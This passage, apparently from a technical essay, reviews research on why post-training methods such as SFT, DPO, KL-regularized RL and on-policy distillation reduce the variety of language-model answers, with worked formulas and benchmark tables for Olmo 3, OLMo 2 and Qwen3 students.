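| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Summary quality dropped sharply without reasoning, so bad summaries may account for much of the recovered variety. On most other tasks, variety stayed about the same.

The test also covered only one way of changing how the model answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, which is to ask the model for several answers together with a probability for each. This is meant to produce more varied answers without further training. If it works on Olmo 3, the model still has some of the variety that ordinary sampling no longer shows.

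### The same pattern in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a different measure on the previous generation, OLMo 2 7B. They gave a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, nine answers to a prompt and measured how well it predicted a tenth. Repetitive answers make the tenth easy to predict. The score is the remaining surprise per byte of text, multiplied by a term that is low for incoherent answers, so that random text does not count as varied.

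| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RL on checked answers | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT removed 32% of the base model's score on the first set of prompts and 23% on the second. DPO removed another 9% and 12%, and RL removed at most 2%. SFT again had the largest effect, and the drop from DPO was between those in the two Olmo 3 results.

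The score depends on how conventional the answers are as well as how varied they are. An answer lowers the score if it is easy to predict, either because it resembles the other nine or because it is conventional in itself. Khoriaty and colleagues found that measures based on word sequences and on meaning agreed with this score. They also cut all answers to a prompt to the same length and dropped prompts with very short answers, which left 189 of the original 300 prompts.

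### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the preference data. They argue that raters favour typical text because people tend to like what is familiar, as psychologists have long found. *Verbalized Sampling* reports finding this *typicality bias* in existing preference datasets. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the result, raters tended to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers were equally correct.

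A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, but raters add α log π_ref(y) to the score of each answer, so that common answers score higher. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

π∗(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β).

With α = 0.5, raters choose A over B only 56% of the time. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 2.3 with β = 0.5, where the exponent is 2. It falls to 1.2 with β = 0.1, where the exponent is 6 and the policy gives A 95% of the time. More data would not prevent this loss of variety, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn their bias too. DPO would have the same optimum if its pairs covered all three answers.

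Khoriaty and colleagues used this theory to predict, before looking at their data, that DPO would reduce the variety of OLMo 2's answers. It did, but the reduction could have had another cause. SFT, which uses no preference pairs, reduced variety more. Typicality bias could have affected SFT only indirectly, if the models that wrote the SFT answers had learned the bias from raters.

The two DPO stages of Olmo 3 also hint that typicality bias reduces variety. Delta Learning uses no judge, so its labels can't reflect a judge's preference for familiar text. Think used such pairs and lost little variety in DPO, whereas Instruct added judged pairs and lost far more. This difference would be expected if GPT judges share this bias, but Instruct also started with more variety to lose. A direct test would run DPO twice from one checkpoint, once on ordinary pairs and once on pairs in which the chosen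 answers are no more typical than the rejected ones.

### Objectives with a concentrated optimum

Narrowing can also follow from the objective itself, even if the raters are unbiased. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the RLHF optimum:

π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β ).

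The relative probability of two answers depends exponentially on their reward difference divided by β, so a small β turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularisation, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by about 22,000. A successfully trained policy therefore gives one answer nearly every time.

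*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It is true that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too, but this offers little protection in practice. With β = 0.1 in the drain example, the optimal model gives answer C less than once in a billion answers.

If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, because a good answer that was rare before training remains rare relative to a common one. Suppose B and C have a reward of 1 and A has 0. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 60% B and 40% C, the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference model. Equal rewards therefore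 explain why training doesn't make good answers more varied, but not why they become less varied.

Imperfect training can explain some of that fall. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised form of GRPO without a KL penalty, in which each kind of solution has its own independent score. With the rewards above, B and C both start with an advantage of 0.5, and the expected updates to their scores are 0.15 and 0.10. B's update is larger because the policy produces B more often, and over time B takes all the probability, even though both earn the same reward. For the same rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues' idealised analysis in *RL's Razor* ended at 60% B and 40% C, so the prediction depends on how one models training.

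*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines another problem, which arises when the network cannot represent the optimum. Suppose only two policies are possible. The first gives the wrong answer, A, 5% of the time and keeps the correct answers, B and C, in their original proportions. The second always gives B. With β = 0.1, the first scores 0.90 on the RLHF objective and the second scores 0.88. With β = 0.05, the first scores 0.93 and the second 0.94. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher because it makes no errors, even though it never gives C.

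*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward and describes the KL penalty as partly offsetting it. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, in which a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and its variety of answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks a good answer that the reference model gives often and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until all of them are equally likely at the optimum. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 1, C would need an extra reward of β log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41 with β = 1, to become as likely as B. They report more varied answers with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. This supports the claim that the target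 affects variety and shows a way to change the target. It does not show that the target caused the loss of variety in Olmo 3, where most of the loss happened in SFT and the RL stage had no KL penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward produces a different optimum from reverse KL, but one that may be just as concentrated. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL, a common remedy that Karouzos and colleagues suggest, therefore may not spread the policy over more of the good answers. The usual intuition that forward KL spreads a policy more widely applies better to distillation, where the KL divergence is the whole objective.

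### Reverse KL in distillation

A student that matches its teacher exactly gives equally varied answers, whichever direction of KL it trained on. The direction matters when the match is inexact, because reverse KL penalizes the student only slightly for dropping some of the teacher's answers.

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Qwen3-1.7B-Base after distillation from Qwen3-8B. They counted the tokens at which a model's prediction had an entropy of at least 1.0, equivalent to an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. On competition mathematics problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens met this threshold, compared with 6.8% of the student's. Each model wrote its own solutions, so the texts differed as well as the predictions.

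Their remedy adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 and keeps ordinary reverse KL elsewhere. They then measured Pass@8, the share of problems that at least one of eight attempts solves. Pass@8 rises with accuracy, but also with variety, since eight identical attempts are no better than one.

| Student | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Gain in Pass@8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.16 | 1.37 |
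| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.80 | 5.05 |

Pass@8 improved more than accuracy, as one would expect if the students' answers had become more varied. However, the largest gain, 5.05 points for the 4B student, comes largely from a few problems. It is an average over six benchmarks, three of which have only 30 or 40 problems each. On those three, the student solved seven more problems than with ordinary distillation, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

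*Learning What to Imitate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, repeated the comparison for the 1.7B student with three training runs and 64 attempts per problem. The student trained with plain reverse KL again had the lowest entropy, and the one trained with forward KL had the highest. The table shows single-attempt accuracy and Pass@64.

| Benchmark | Single attempt: forward KL | Reverse KL | Entropy-aware | Pass@64: forward KL | Reverse KL | Entropy-aware |
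|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 34.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| MATH500 | 59.7 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| Minerva | 23.7 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 57.5 |

The student trained with forward KL was less accurate than the reverse-KL student on every benchmark with one attempt, but did as well or slightly better with 64. Its extra variety therefore included correct solutions as well as errors. The entropy-aware method did not reproduce its earlier advantage. Its Pass@8 was higher than plain reverse KL's on GSM8K and Minerva but lower on the other two benchmarks.

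Both studies measured variety in mathematics, where a checker can identify the good answers. On contested questions, the range of stances a student takes depends first on its teacher. If the teacher were as narrow as the final Olmo 3 models are on PRISM, training with forward KL would reproduce that narrowness in the student.
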